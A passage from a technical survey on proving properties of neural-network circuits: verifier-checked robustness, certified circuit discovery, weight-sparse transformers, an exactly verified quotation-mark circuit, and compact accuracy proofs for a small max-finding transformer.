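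Patching robustness gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of circuits found by patching with zeros and 33.3% of those found by patching with averages were robust to the full range of replacements. The networks are all small vision models, and the components are neurons or convolutional filters. The experiments don't show that the method can handle a language model, and Hadad and colleagues say their main constraint is the limits of current verifiers.

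They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their exclusive-or network outputs $x_2$ and has six parts, which compute $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $v_6 = 0$.

| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
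| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

The full network isn't locally minimal, because $v_6$ is always zero and can be removed. The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ isn't subset-minimal, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel and can be removed together. Neither component can be removed from the circuit $v_2, v_4$, which computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, but $v_1$ alone also computes $x_2$.

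Removing components one at a time, until removing any other would make the circuit unfaithful, generally guarantees only local minimality. It also guarantees subset-minimality if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic when a circuit must be robust to changes in the input and the patched activations at the same time. Their proof requires that the patching region contain the input region and that a single input can produce any mixture of activations from different inputs.

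The second condition is hard to meet. If two neurons both copy an input $x$, one input can set the first to 0 and another can set the second to 1, but no single input can do both. Networks have many dependencies of this kind, so anyone who uses the theorem has to check the condition.

With monotonicity, one can also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible without trying every smaller one. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. If the known blocking sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$, for example, no faithful circuit can have fewer than two components. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components, and in some runs the circuit they had already found matched this lower bound, which proved that it was the smallest possible.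 Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in general.

### A guarantee about the discovery method

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies whether a discovery algorithm would still select the same components if a few of the examples it learned from were changed. The method works with any such algorithm. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than a fraction $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

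Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability at least $p^r$, the random deletions remove every example affected by the edits, and the algorithm then sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half if

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}$$

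With the settings for the vision experiments, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit.

The paper's theorem is stronger than this argument supports. It states that the decision itself stays the same, but a selection rate can fall below $\tau$ and still be above one half. For instance, an algorithm might always select a component unless one particular bad example is present. Without that example, the component's rate is 100%, and the method certifies it. After someone adds the example, the algorithm selects the component only when the random deletion removes the example, which happens 60% of the time. This rate is below 95%, so the method abstains and the component leaves the circuit after a single edit. The argument guarantees only that a component certified as in won't become one that most runs leave out, and vice versa. Because the rates come from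 1,000 random runs, even this holds only with 99.9% confidence.

The results for GPT-2 small are still useful. On the indirect object task, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the connections and the ordinary one kept 30%, both with 100% accuracy. On Greater-Than, the certified circuit kept 1% and the ordinary one kept 4%. Removing connections that depend on the choice of examples seems to be a good way to shrink circuits.

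Stability doesn't make a circuit faithful, though. An algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. The accuracy scores don't show faithfulness either, because, as with the docstring circuit, they measure right answers rather than agreement with the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full vision model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must often disagree. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class.

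### Why a ball in embedding space isn't a set of sentences

Changing an image's pixels slightly produces another image, but a small region around a sentence's embeddings usually contains no other sentence. Replacing one token with another requires moving its vector all the way to the new token's vector, and the points between the two don't correspond to any text.

Zhang and colleagues measured these distances for the 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary, using the largest difference in any coordinate, which is also how they define the radius. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. A radius of 0.002 is therefore 15 times too small to turn any token into another. Even though every token can move at once, the original sentence is the only real one in the region. Distances in GPT-2 may differ, since it has its own embeddings.

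A larger ball would eventually include other tokens, but it would also include far more points that no text produces, and the bounds would probably become useless before the ball reached another token. Certificates for small balls are relevant if someone can alter the embeddings directly, as in some gradient-based attacks, but they don't cover a user changing "John" to "Mary".

One alternative is to build the region around real sentences. Zhang and colleagues took five paraphrases of equal length and enclosed them, with all the points between them, in a single set up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual ball. Across three groups of paraphrases, they certified the top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head in BERT-tiny's first layer and 0% to 57% for the other. Each certificate covers at least five sentences, though most points in its region still don't correspond to text.

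For a single head, one can avoid the space between tokens altogether. Ataei shows that the exact worst case is efficient to compute when each position has a list of permitted tokens. Fix the query, and let $h_j$ be what the token at position $j$ would contribute along the chosen direction if it got all the attention. The head's output reaches a level $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} \ge \lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0$$

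Each term on the right depends on only one token, so for a given $\lambda$ a program can choose the worst token at each position separately. It then searches for the highest $\lambda$ that some choice of tokens can reach. With ten positions and 100 permitted tokens at each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, but the program evaluates only 1,000 terms for each $\lambda$ it tries. If the query token can also vary, the program repeats the search for each possible query token.

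This covers only real text, not invented points in between. It works for a head in the first layer, where the vector at each position depends only on the token there. In later layers, changing one token also changes the vectors at the positions after it, so the program can no longer choose the tokens one at a time.

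## Circuits proved exactly over a finite list of prompts

A fixed list of prompts contains only real text, and a program can compute a circuit's exact behavior on each prompt instead of bounding it. This is easiest when the circuit is small and uses only simple arithmetic. Few circuits in ordinary models meet both conditions, so some researchers have changed the models.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

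Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

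They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to delete as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes. They replaced each deleted node's value with its average over the training data (mean ablation). The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with similar overall loss.

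The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges, where each edge is a single nonzero weight. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit.

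Some of the best evidence for these circuits comes from predicting when the model will fail. In another task, the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. With $b$ open brackets among $n$ tokens, the average is roughly proportional to $b/n$. Two brackets among 20 tokens give 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model and dense models of similar ability do make this mistake, which a proof covering only short lists would miss.

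Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. They haven't managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. To partly get around this, they trained sparse models together with linear maps that translate to and from a dense model's activations. In an early test, they changed one quote-type channel in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quotation mark.

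### Pruning can find a circuit the model doesn't use

Gao and colleagues also deleted each circuit from the full model, which badly damaged performance on the task. But they acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests with resampling ablation, circuits held up much less well.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task. After phrases such as "when Rita was at the store," the circuit had to predict "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one, instead of the usual "she" and "he". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task.

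Another test used prompts like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model got 81% of prompts right when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second method. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

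Layer normalization explains part of the problem. After pruning, the residual stream is smaller, so the final normalization magnifies it more, and a few nodes can affect the logits as much as many did before. When Drori fixed the normalization scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, but some still generalized badly. These experiments used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so their circuits may be more faithful. Drori blames the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

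*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, a far larger fraction than in dense ones. Weights with clear meanings would make a proof easier to write, but the explanations of the weights would still need checking.

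### Four properties of a circuit

*Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a May 2026 preprint by independent researcher Neel Somani, revised that July, proves properties of circuits. The circuits consist of connections, or edges, between whole components, such as an MLP layer and an attention head, so a single edge can contain hundreds of thousands of weights.

Let $X$ be the list of prompts, and let $d_C(x)$ be whichever of two candidate tokens circuit $C$ scores higher on prompt $x$. For quotation marks, the candidates are a single and a double closing mark. A short reference program $P$ gives the right answer. Somani defines four properties:

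| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | $d_C(x) = P(x)$ for every $x \in X$ |
| Invariance | $d_C(x) = d_C(x')$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ only in ways declared irrelevant, such as the words inside the quotation |
| Edge necessity | For each edge $e$, zeroing it changes $d_C(x)$ for at least one $x \in X$ |
| Robustness | Changing every coordinate of the final residual stream by at most $\epsilon$ never changes $d_C(x)$, for any $x \in X$ |

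Equivalence compares the circuit with the right answer, not with the full model. A circuit can therefore satisfy equivalence even if the model makes mistakes or uses another method. Even if every edge in a circuit is necessary, a smaller circuit with different edges may exist.

If the model has no final normalization, robustness has an exact formula. Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $u_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The token's logit is $u_t^\top r + b_t$, where $b_t$ is a constant. Let $y$ be the chosen token and $t$ the other candidate, with margin $m$ between them. If $r$ changes by a vector $\eta$ whose coordinates are all between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the new margin is

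$$m + (u_y-u_t)^\top\eta \;\ge\; m-\epsilon\sum_i |u_{y,i}-u_{t,i}| \;=\; m-\epsilon\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1$$

The margin reaches this minimum when every coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$ in its most harmful direction. The choice therefore survives every allowed change exactly when $\epsilon$ is below

$$\rho=\frac{m}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}$$

For example, take $u_y=(2,-1,0.5)$, $u_t=(0.5,1,0.5)$ and $r=(0.2,-0.2,1)$, with both constants zero. The logits are 1.1 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.7. The unembedding vectors differ by $(1.5,-2,0)$. The absolute values of its entries add up to 3.5, so the radius is $0.7/3.5=0.2$. Moving the first coordinate of $r$ down by 0.2 and the second up by 0.2 gives $r=(0,0,1)$, where the two logits are equal.

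This radius is tight, unlike the bounds on attention, because only a linear calculation remains after the change. But the change comes after all the attention and MLP layers, so the result doesn't cover how replacing a word in the prompt, or slightly changing its embedding, would affect the answer.

### Proofs for models with 8,000 parameters

The smallest test model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. In one task it predicts a closing quotation mark, and in another it predicts whether a closing bracket is square or curly. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six. Somani verified all four properties for both circuits, with $\epsilon=0.01$ for robustness.

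The robustness proof depended on the training run. The model used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalization. The verifier returns "unknown" unless it can show that no allowed change crosses from one linear piece into another. In a second model with the same intended design, it returned "unknown" for both tasks, even with $\epsilon=0.001$, because 64 of the 128 inputs in each task were too close to a boundary between pieces. Somani found no change that altered a decision, so the model may still have been robust. When he trained a version without normalization, the proofs succeeded at every radius he tested, up to 0.01.

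He also replaced the attention patterns in these small circuits with programs, which cut the number of logical statements per edge from about 66,000 to 31,000. Further training at first restored the right answers, but the model didn't depend on the programs because it could route information around them. Additional training penalties eventually fixed this in the small model, but the problem came back at larger scale.

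### Looking for an exact circuit at GPT-2 scale

The larger model has the dimensions of GPT-2 small but isn't OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2. Somani trained it with two changes that make exact calculation easier. Its MLPs use LeakyReLU, which is linear on each side of zero. Its attention heads replace softmax with sparsemax, which needs no exponentials and can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

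He then used 5,000 more training steps to remove layer normalization, replacing each of the 25 input-dependent divisions with division by a constant that he could fold into neighbouring weights. This raised the loss on web text by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. An ordinary model trained in the same way had a loss of 3.1340, and using BandNorm from the start gave a loss of 3.3180.

Somani next looked for a small circuit that always made the right choice. A pilot seemed to succeed, but its 128 prompts were only 16 distinct prompts, each repeated eight times. He then ran three rounds, each with fresh prompts for the final test. After each round, he added those prompts to the data for choosing the next circuit and never tested on them again.

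| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts in the test | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The quote circuit in the last round had 17 edges and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit missed none, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. Its 158 nodes are just enough for those heads, all 12 MLP layers, the input and the output, so it hardly singled out any part of the model. Its perfect score is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6% on similar prompts, at 95% confidence.

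Both tasks need the model to find an opening symbol and produce the matching closing symbol. Somani attributes the difference in circuit size to how this particular model spreads the two behaviours across its components. That seems reasonable, though results from one model and one search method can't show how common such differences are.

### Replacing attention with short programs

After these failures, Somani stopped looking for an exact circuit in the trained model and built one. He combined the 768 prompts used for selection with the 512 test prompts from the last round into a fixed list of 1,280, half with single quotation marks and half with double. He used this list as the domain of the proof and had no further test set.

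The selected quote circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. For each head, a search tried to replace the QK circuit with a short program that determines where the head attends using only the tokens' identities and positions. Such a program might make the head attend to the latest opening quotation mark, for example. Learned matrices still determine what the head reads and writes. The search accepted a program only if the circuit made the right choice on every prompt in the list, but it didn't require the program to reproduce the head's original attention weights.

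With a looser standard, programs can replace many more heads. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) asked a language model to write Python programs that reproduce attention patterns. They collected fewer than 1,000 programs for heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. This is evidence that many heads follow fairly simple patterns, though the 16% figure is only an average.

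Somani had to adjust his programs before the full model always answered correctly. He eventually achieved this by training the whole model, but removing both programs then did not change its answers. The model therefore had another way to do the task, so he had to find out whether the training had created it.

### The model works without the two heads

To find out, Somani went back to the model without normalization, as it was before he installed any programs. He zeroed heads 7.11 and 9.0 together, and the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98.1%. Most of the backup route therefore already existed, and training the whole model had only extended it to the other 24 prompts.

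Zeroing the whole selected circuit left 710 correct answers, not far above the 640 from always choosing the same mark. So the backup probably shares other parts of the circuit, even though it doesn't need the two heads.

He then froze everything except the matrices that determine what the program heads read and write. When these heads' output is set to zero, the trained matrices have no effect, so the rest of the model behaves exactly as it did before training. Training therefore can't create a new way to do the task without the programs, but any way the model already had remains. After training, the full model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, and with both program heads removed it still answered 1,256 correctly. Perplexity on web text rose from 24.67 to 25.57. Adjusting two numbers, one for the overall strength of each head, was also enough to get every prompt right.

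Removing head 9.0 alone changed no decision, so the head was not necessary on its own. Somani had planned to require that each head matter individually, but he changed this requirement after seeing the result and reports the change. The new requirements are weaker because they consider the two heads together and test individual edges only inside the extracted circuit. An edge can therefore be proved necessary in the circuit even though the full model usually makes the same decisions without it.

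### The three-edge circuit

A final search dropped head 9.0 and left a single chain:

$$\text{embedding} \rightarrow \text{MLP 0} \rightarrow \text{program head 7.11} \rightarrow \text{logits}$$

This circuit resembles the string-closing circuit in the sparse models, where an early MLP also identifies the quotation mark and a later head copies its type. Somani doesn't claim the two circuits are identical.

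An earlier version of the verifier kept intermediate values as variables and took about 494 seconds just to encode one prompt. At that rate, the full list would take about a week. The final version handles one prompt at a time and replaces the variables with their exact values. The program determines where the head attends, and the sign of each LeakyReLU input determines which linear piece applies, so each prompt only requires a calculation with fractions.

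The whole check took 66.61 seconds, and all four properties held on the list. Each of the three edges was necessary on 640 prompts. The smallest robustness radius was 0.01515, above the required 0.01, and the median was 0.02261. The smallest radius is about 5% of the typical spread of the residual stream's coordinates near the end of the full model, which was about 0.3.

### What the proof adds to running the prompts

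Somani acknowledges that running every prompt is enough to compare discrete decisions. This covers three of the four properties. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts establishes equivalence, and invariance follows because prompts that differ only in the quoted words have the same correct answer. Edge necessity takes at most 3,840 more runs, one for each prompt and edge. The count of 640 per edge is what one would expect from a chain. Cutting a chain anywhere stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output, so the circuit always chooses the same mark, which is wrong on half of a balanced list.

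The robustness claim is broader because it covers infinitely many changes to the residual stream. But once the margin is known, the formula gives the answer directly, and the solver needed no measurable search time. The check uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't decide a close comparison. The exact logits differed from the ordinary software's by at most about $10^{-8}$, but the proof doesn't cover that software's rounded calculations.

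The attention program may not be essential to this kind of proof either. On a given prompt, the query-key products that make attention hard to bound are fixed numbers. Sparsemax uses only arithmetic and comparisons, so an exact calculation could in principle evaluate the original attention head too. The program does clearly add a rule that people can read.

A solver is more useful when it can search inputs that nobody has listed, and here it found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts, a synthetic input at most three tokens long. So the theorem can't extend to quotation marks in general. The theorem also compares only the logits of the two quotation marks, so a third token could have a higher logit than either. Somani used all 1,280 prompts to choose the program, train the head and select the final circuit, so the result gives no evidence about performance on new prompts.

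The theorem also doesn't show how the original model closes quotations, because it applies to a circuit in an altered model. The altered model can usually close them without the program heads. The evidence for the full altered model is a run through the list in ordinary arithmetic, in which it made the right choice every time.

### Checking a program against an unchanged circuit

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* also describes a way to test a program without installing it in the model. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), an earlier project by Somani, used the same basic approach on small circuits from OpenAI's sparse models. A small ReLU network learns to imitate the circuit over a bounded set of abstract inputs. A solver then searches for an input in that set on which the network and the proposed program disagree. If the network matches the circuit on every input in the set, and the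 program matches the network, the program matches the circuit on that set.

For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the imitation network always agree. For a quote circuit, the proposed program had matched every example used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its imitation chose a single one. The program therefore describes this circuit incorrectly, even though its answer looks more sensible.

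Gao and colleagues presented *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, and Drori's replication gives some independent evidence about their method. Somani's single-author preprint doesn't seem to have an independent replication or a detailed critique yet. He has released the code and the verification records for each prompt, so others can repeat the checks. He next plans to build a bracket circuit in the same way, which would test whether the method also works for a behaviour that the search could isolate only by keeping every head.

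## Proved accuracy bounds for whole small models

Running every prompt is practical for a list of 1,280, but a model that reads just four numbers from 0 to 63 has $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered a model of this kind to find shorter proofs about it. They used what they learned to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs, with only a small part of the computation needed to run every input.

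These theorems apply to the whole trained model, so they don't depend on a separate claim that an extracted circuit is faithful. They bound the model's average accuracy over the domain.

### A theorem about a program

Let $s(M)$ be the share of all inputs that a model $M$ gets right. Half of the proof is a theorem about a program $C$, which reads a model's weights and returns a number:

$$\text{for every model } M' \text{ of this architecture:} \quad C(M') \le s(M')$$

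The other half is a record of running $C$ on the model's weights. If $C$ returns 0.95, the model gets at least 95% of inputs right. The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so a wrong explanation of the model can lower the bound but can't make it false.

A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem, and so does one that runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy. Useful programs lie between these extremes. Gross and colleagues compare programs by proof length and tightness. Proof length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs, since the theorem itself is short by comparison. Tightness is the proved bound divided by the true accuracy.

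The explanation of the model determines what $C$ calculates and what it leaves out. $C$ uses worst-case values for everything left out, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part scores the right answer 5 points above its rival. If the unexplained part can shift that gap by at most 3, $C$ counts the input as correct. If the best available limit on the shift is 6, $C$ counts the input as wrong, even if the real shift is only 0.1. Zero, mean and resampling ablation can't provide this kind of guarantee because they each try only particular replacement values.

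### How the model finds the largest number

The task is to output the largest of four numbers, similar to the one-head example from the transformer circuits tutorial. The model has one layer with one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and no MLP or layer normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The copies averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

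Multiplying out the QK circuit gives a 64-by-64 table of attention scores between the last number and every number the head could attend to. A singular value decomposition splits this table into simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row, in order of size. The largest is about 620 times the size of the next. Its query side is nearly constant and its key side rises steadily, so larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, so each number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 10, 40, 25, 38, the 40 gets about 92% of the attention and the 38 gets nearly all the rest.

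The OV circuit then copies the attended number, raising that number's logit by about 22 more than it raises the average logit of the other numbers. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one sequence in about 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7.

The last number also affects the logits through a direct path that skips the head, but this effect is small, as is the effect of position. When the researchers zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy rose only from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is about the strongest evidence ablation can give for the explanation, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

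### From 16.8 million inputs to 179,000 cases

The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence, which takes about $2^{47}$ operations by Gross and colleagues' estimate. A much shorter proof, called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, depends on an argument about averages.

Fix the largest number $m$, the last number, and a wrong answer $t$. For each position $i$, let $w_i$ be the attention weight before the softmax divides by the total. Let $v_i$ be how much full attention to that position would raise $t$'s logit relative to $m$'s, and let $u$ be the direct path's contribution to the same difference. The model prefers $m$ to $t$ when

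$$u + \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i} < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i\,(v_i + u) < 0$$

If we ignore position, each term on the right depends only on the number at that position and on the choices we fixed. Now take the sequence 12, 30, 50, 7. Let $F$ be the sum of the terms for 50 and 7, and let $g(x)$ be the term for any other number $x$. Suppose the model prefers 50 to $t$ on 12, 12, 50, 7 and on 30, 30, 50, 7. Then

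$$F + 2g(12) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F + 2g(30) < 0, \quad\text{so}\quad F + g(12) + g(30) < 0$$

The last inequality is the average of the other two, and it means the model also prefers 50 on the original sequence. So it's enough to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number, and copies of at most one other number.

The full theorem also accounts for position, by assuming the worst possible order. That leaves about 179,000 combinations of largest number, last number, third number and number of copies. For each pair of largest and last numbers, the program finds which third numbers pass and counts the sequences built from them. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and 45 of the 50 smaller numbers pass. The largest number can go in any of the first three positions, and the other two need smaller numbers, so the program counts $3 \times 45^2 = 6{,}075$ of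 the $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ sequences as correct. The model may well be right on many of the others, but the program doesn't count those.

The cubic proof's lower bound on accuracy averages 0.9531 across the 151 models. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force.

The method also works for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more models, most of them on lists of five, ten or 20 numbers from the same range, and the average cubic bounds for those lengths were 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884. There are about $10^{36}$ possible lists of 20 numbers. Running a model on all of them would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the cubic proof took less than two minutes. This is the paper's strongest result, because enumeration is infeasible for lists of 20.

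All these bounds assume that every sequence is equally likely. Because the program works case by case, one can reweight its results for another distribution. The bound would be lower if the new distribution gave more probability to sequences that the program couldn't verify.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues then wrote 100 programs whose computation grows more slowly than the cube of the vocabulary size. To keep growth this slow, the programs can't check each possible third number separately. Instead, they group all numbers at least a certain gap below the largest and use the most harmful one for the whole group.

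The attention pattern explains why this works. In one model the researchers examined closely, full attention to the largest number typically gives it a lead of at least 7 over every other logit, while full attention to a smaller number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. But a number one step below the largest gets only about 0.3 times as much attention, which reduces its effect to about 13. The effect falls to 1.1 at three steps and 0.3 at four, so the exact value of a number hardly matters once it is more than a few steps below the largest.

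Finding the right gaps can take a long search, but the search isn't part of the proof. The program only has to read a table of gaps and verify that they work. Sequences that fall inside the gaps count as wrong, and they alone make up about 6.9% of sequences in that model.

Another way to save computation is to bound two contributions separately and add the results. Like interval arithmetic, this can miss that the two largely cancel, so the researchers move the average of one contribution into the calculation for the other. Most of the cancellation then happens before they take the minimum. This change raised the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

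The shortest proofs also replace some matrices with low-rank approximations, which keep only the components with the largest singular values. The proofs then bound the approximation error without multiplying the original matrices together.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
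| Sub-cubic, contributions bounded separately | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank QK circuit | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
| Both low-rank | $2^{21}$ | 0.610 |
| Low-rank QK circuit, cheapest error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.316 |
| Low-rank direct path, error bounded by singular values alone | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 |

The bound in the last row covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat a single number four times, such as 40, 40, 40, 40, which the program checks separately. The proof effectively fails, even though the model is almost always right and the direct path hardly affects its output.

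For a model this small, the shorter proofs don't offer a very good trade-off between computation and guaranteed accuracy. Going from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic one reduces computation by a factor of about 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points. The low-rank versions don't reduce computation any further at this size, though the computation they need grows more slowly with model size. Every program still multiplies out the OV circuit, because the researchers found no way to prove that it copies using less computation.

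### How small errors add up

The weak bounds come mainly from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small deviations from the explanation that follow no describable pattern. These deviations mostly cancel when the model runs. A proof can't assume this, so unless it calculates their total, it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up.

The difference grows quickly when matrices are multiplied. For example, if four matrices have random entries of 1 or $-1$ and the three inner dimensions are all 32, each entry of their product is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms, each 1 or $-1$. The sum's typical size is about $\sqrt{32{,}768} \approx 181$, but the best bound that uses only the absolute values of the matrix entries is 32,768.

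The attention scores in the Max-of-4 model come from the product of four matrices: the query-side embeddings, $W_Q$, $W_K$, and the key-side embeddings. The researchers removed the largest pieces from each matrix, which left four remainders that looked like noise. The table shows how much the product of these remainders could change one number's attention score relative to another's in one model. The last column compares each figure with the score difference between neighbouring numbers, which is about 7 before the model divides the scores by a constant.

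| How to bound the error | Largest difference | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the last product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four remainders | about 43 | 6 |
| Bound every product in turn | 97.06 | 14 |
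| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is about a quarter of a step, so it could hardly matter. But a proof that uses the bound of 97.06 can show that the largest number attracts more attention than another number only if the two differ by at least about 14. Only about 40% of sequences have a gap that wide. With this bound and a low-rank direct path, the proved accuracy for this model is 0.293.

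To see where the looseness comes from, take a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$. The difference between two entries of $aB$ satisfies

$$\max_{i,j}\big((aB)_i - (aB)_j\big) \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k| \max_{i,j}\,(B_{k,i} - B_{k,j})$$

The right side can be larger because it uses the worst pair of entries for each $k$ separately, rather than one pair for all $k$. If the proof applies this inequality to successive products, the slack multiplies from one step to the next.

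The remedy is easy here because multiplying out four small matrices takes almost no time. In a model with many layers, softmax and MLPs separate the matrices, so they can't be multiplied together directly. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel, in which case a better explanation of the mechanism wouldn't help. They suggest that future work might settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases.

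### Paper, program and rounding

Gross and colleagues proved the theorem about $C$ in ordinary mathematical prose, and some of the proofs for the sub-cubic programs are only sketches. They ran the programs on the trained weights. The paper doesn't include records of those runs, but the code is public, so anyone can repeat them. A sceptic would still have to check the written argument and confirm that the code matches it. A Lean version of the theorem would remove much of that work.

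There is also a gap between the theorem, which is about real numbers, and the software, which rounds. Let $b$ be the number that the software returns. Suppose rounding changes the output of $C$ by less than $\varepsilon$ and the model's accuracy by less than $\varepsilon'$. Then the accuracy of the model that actually runs is at least

$$b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$$

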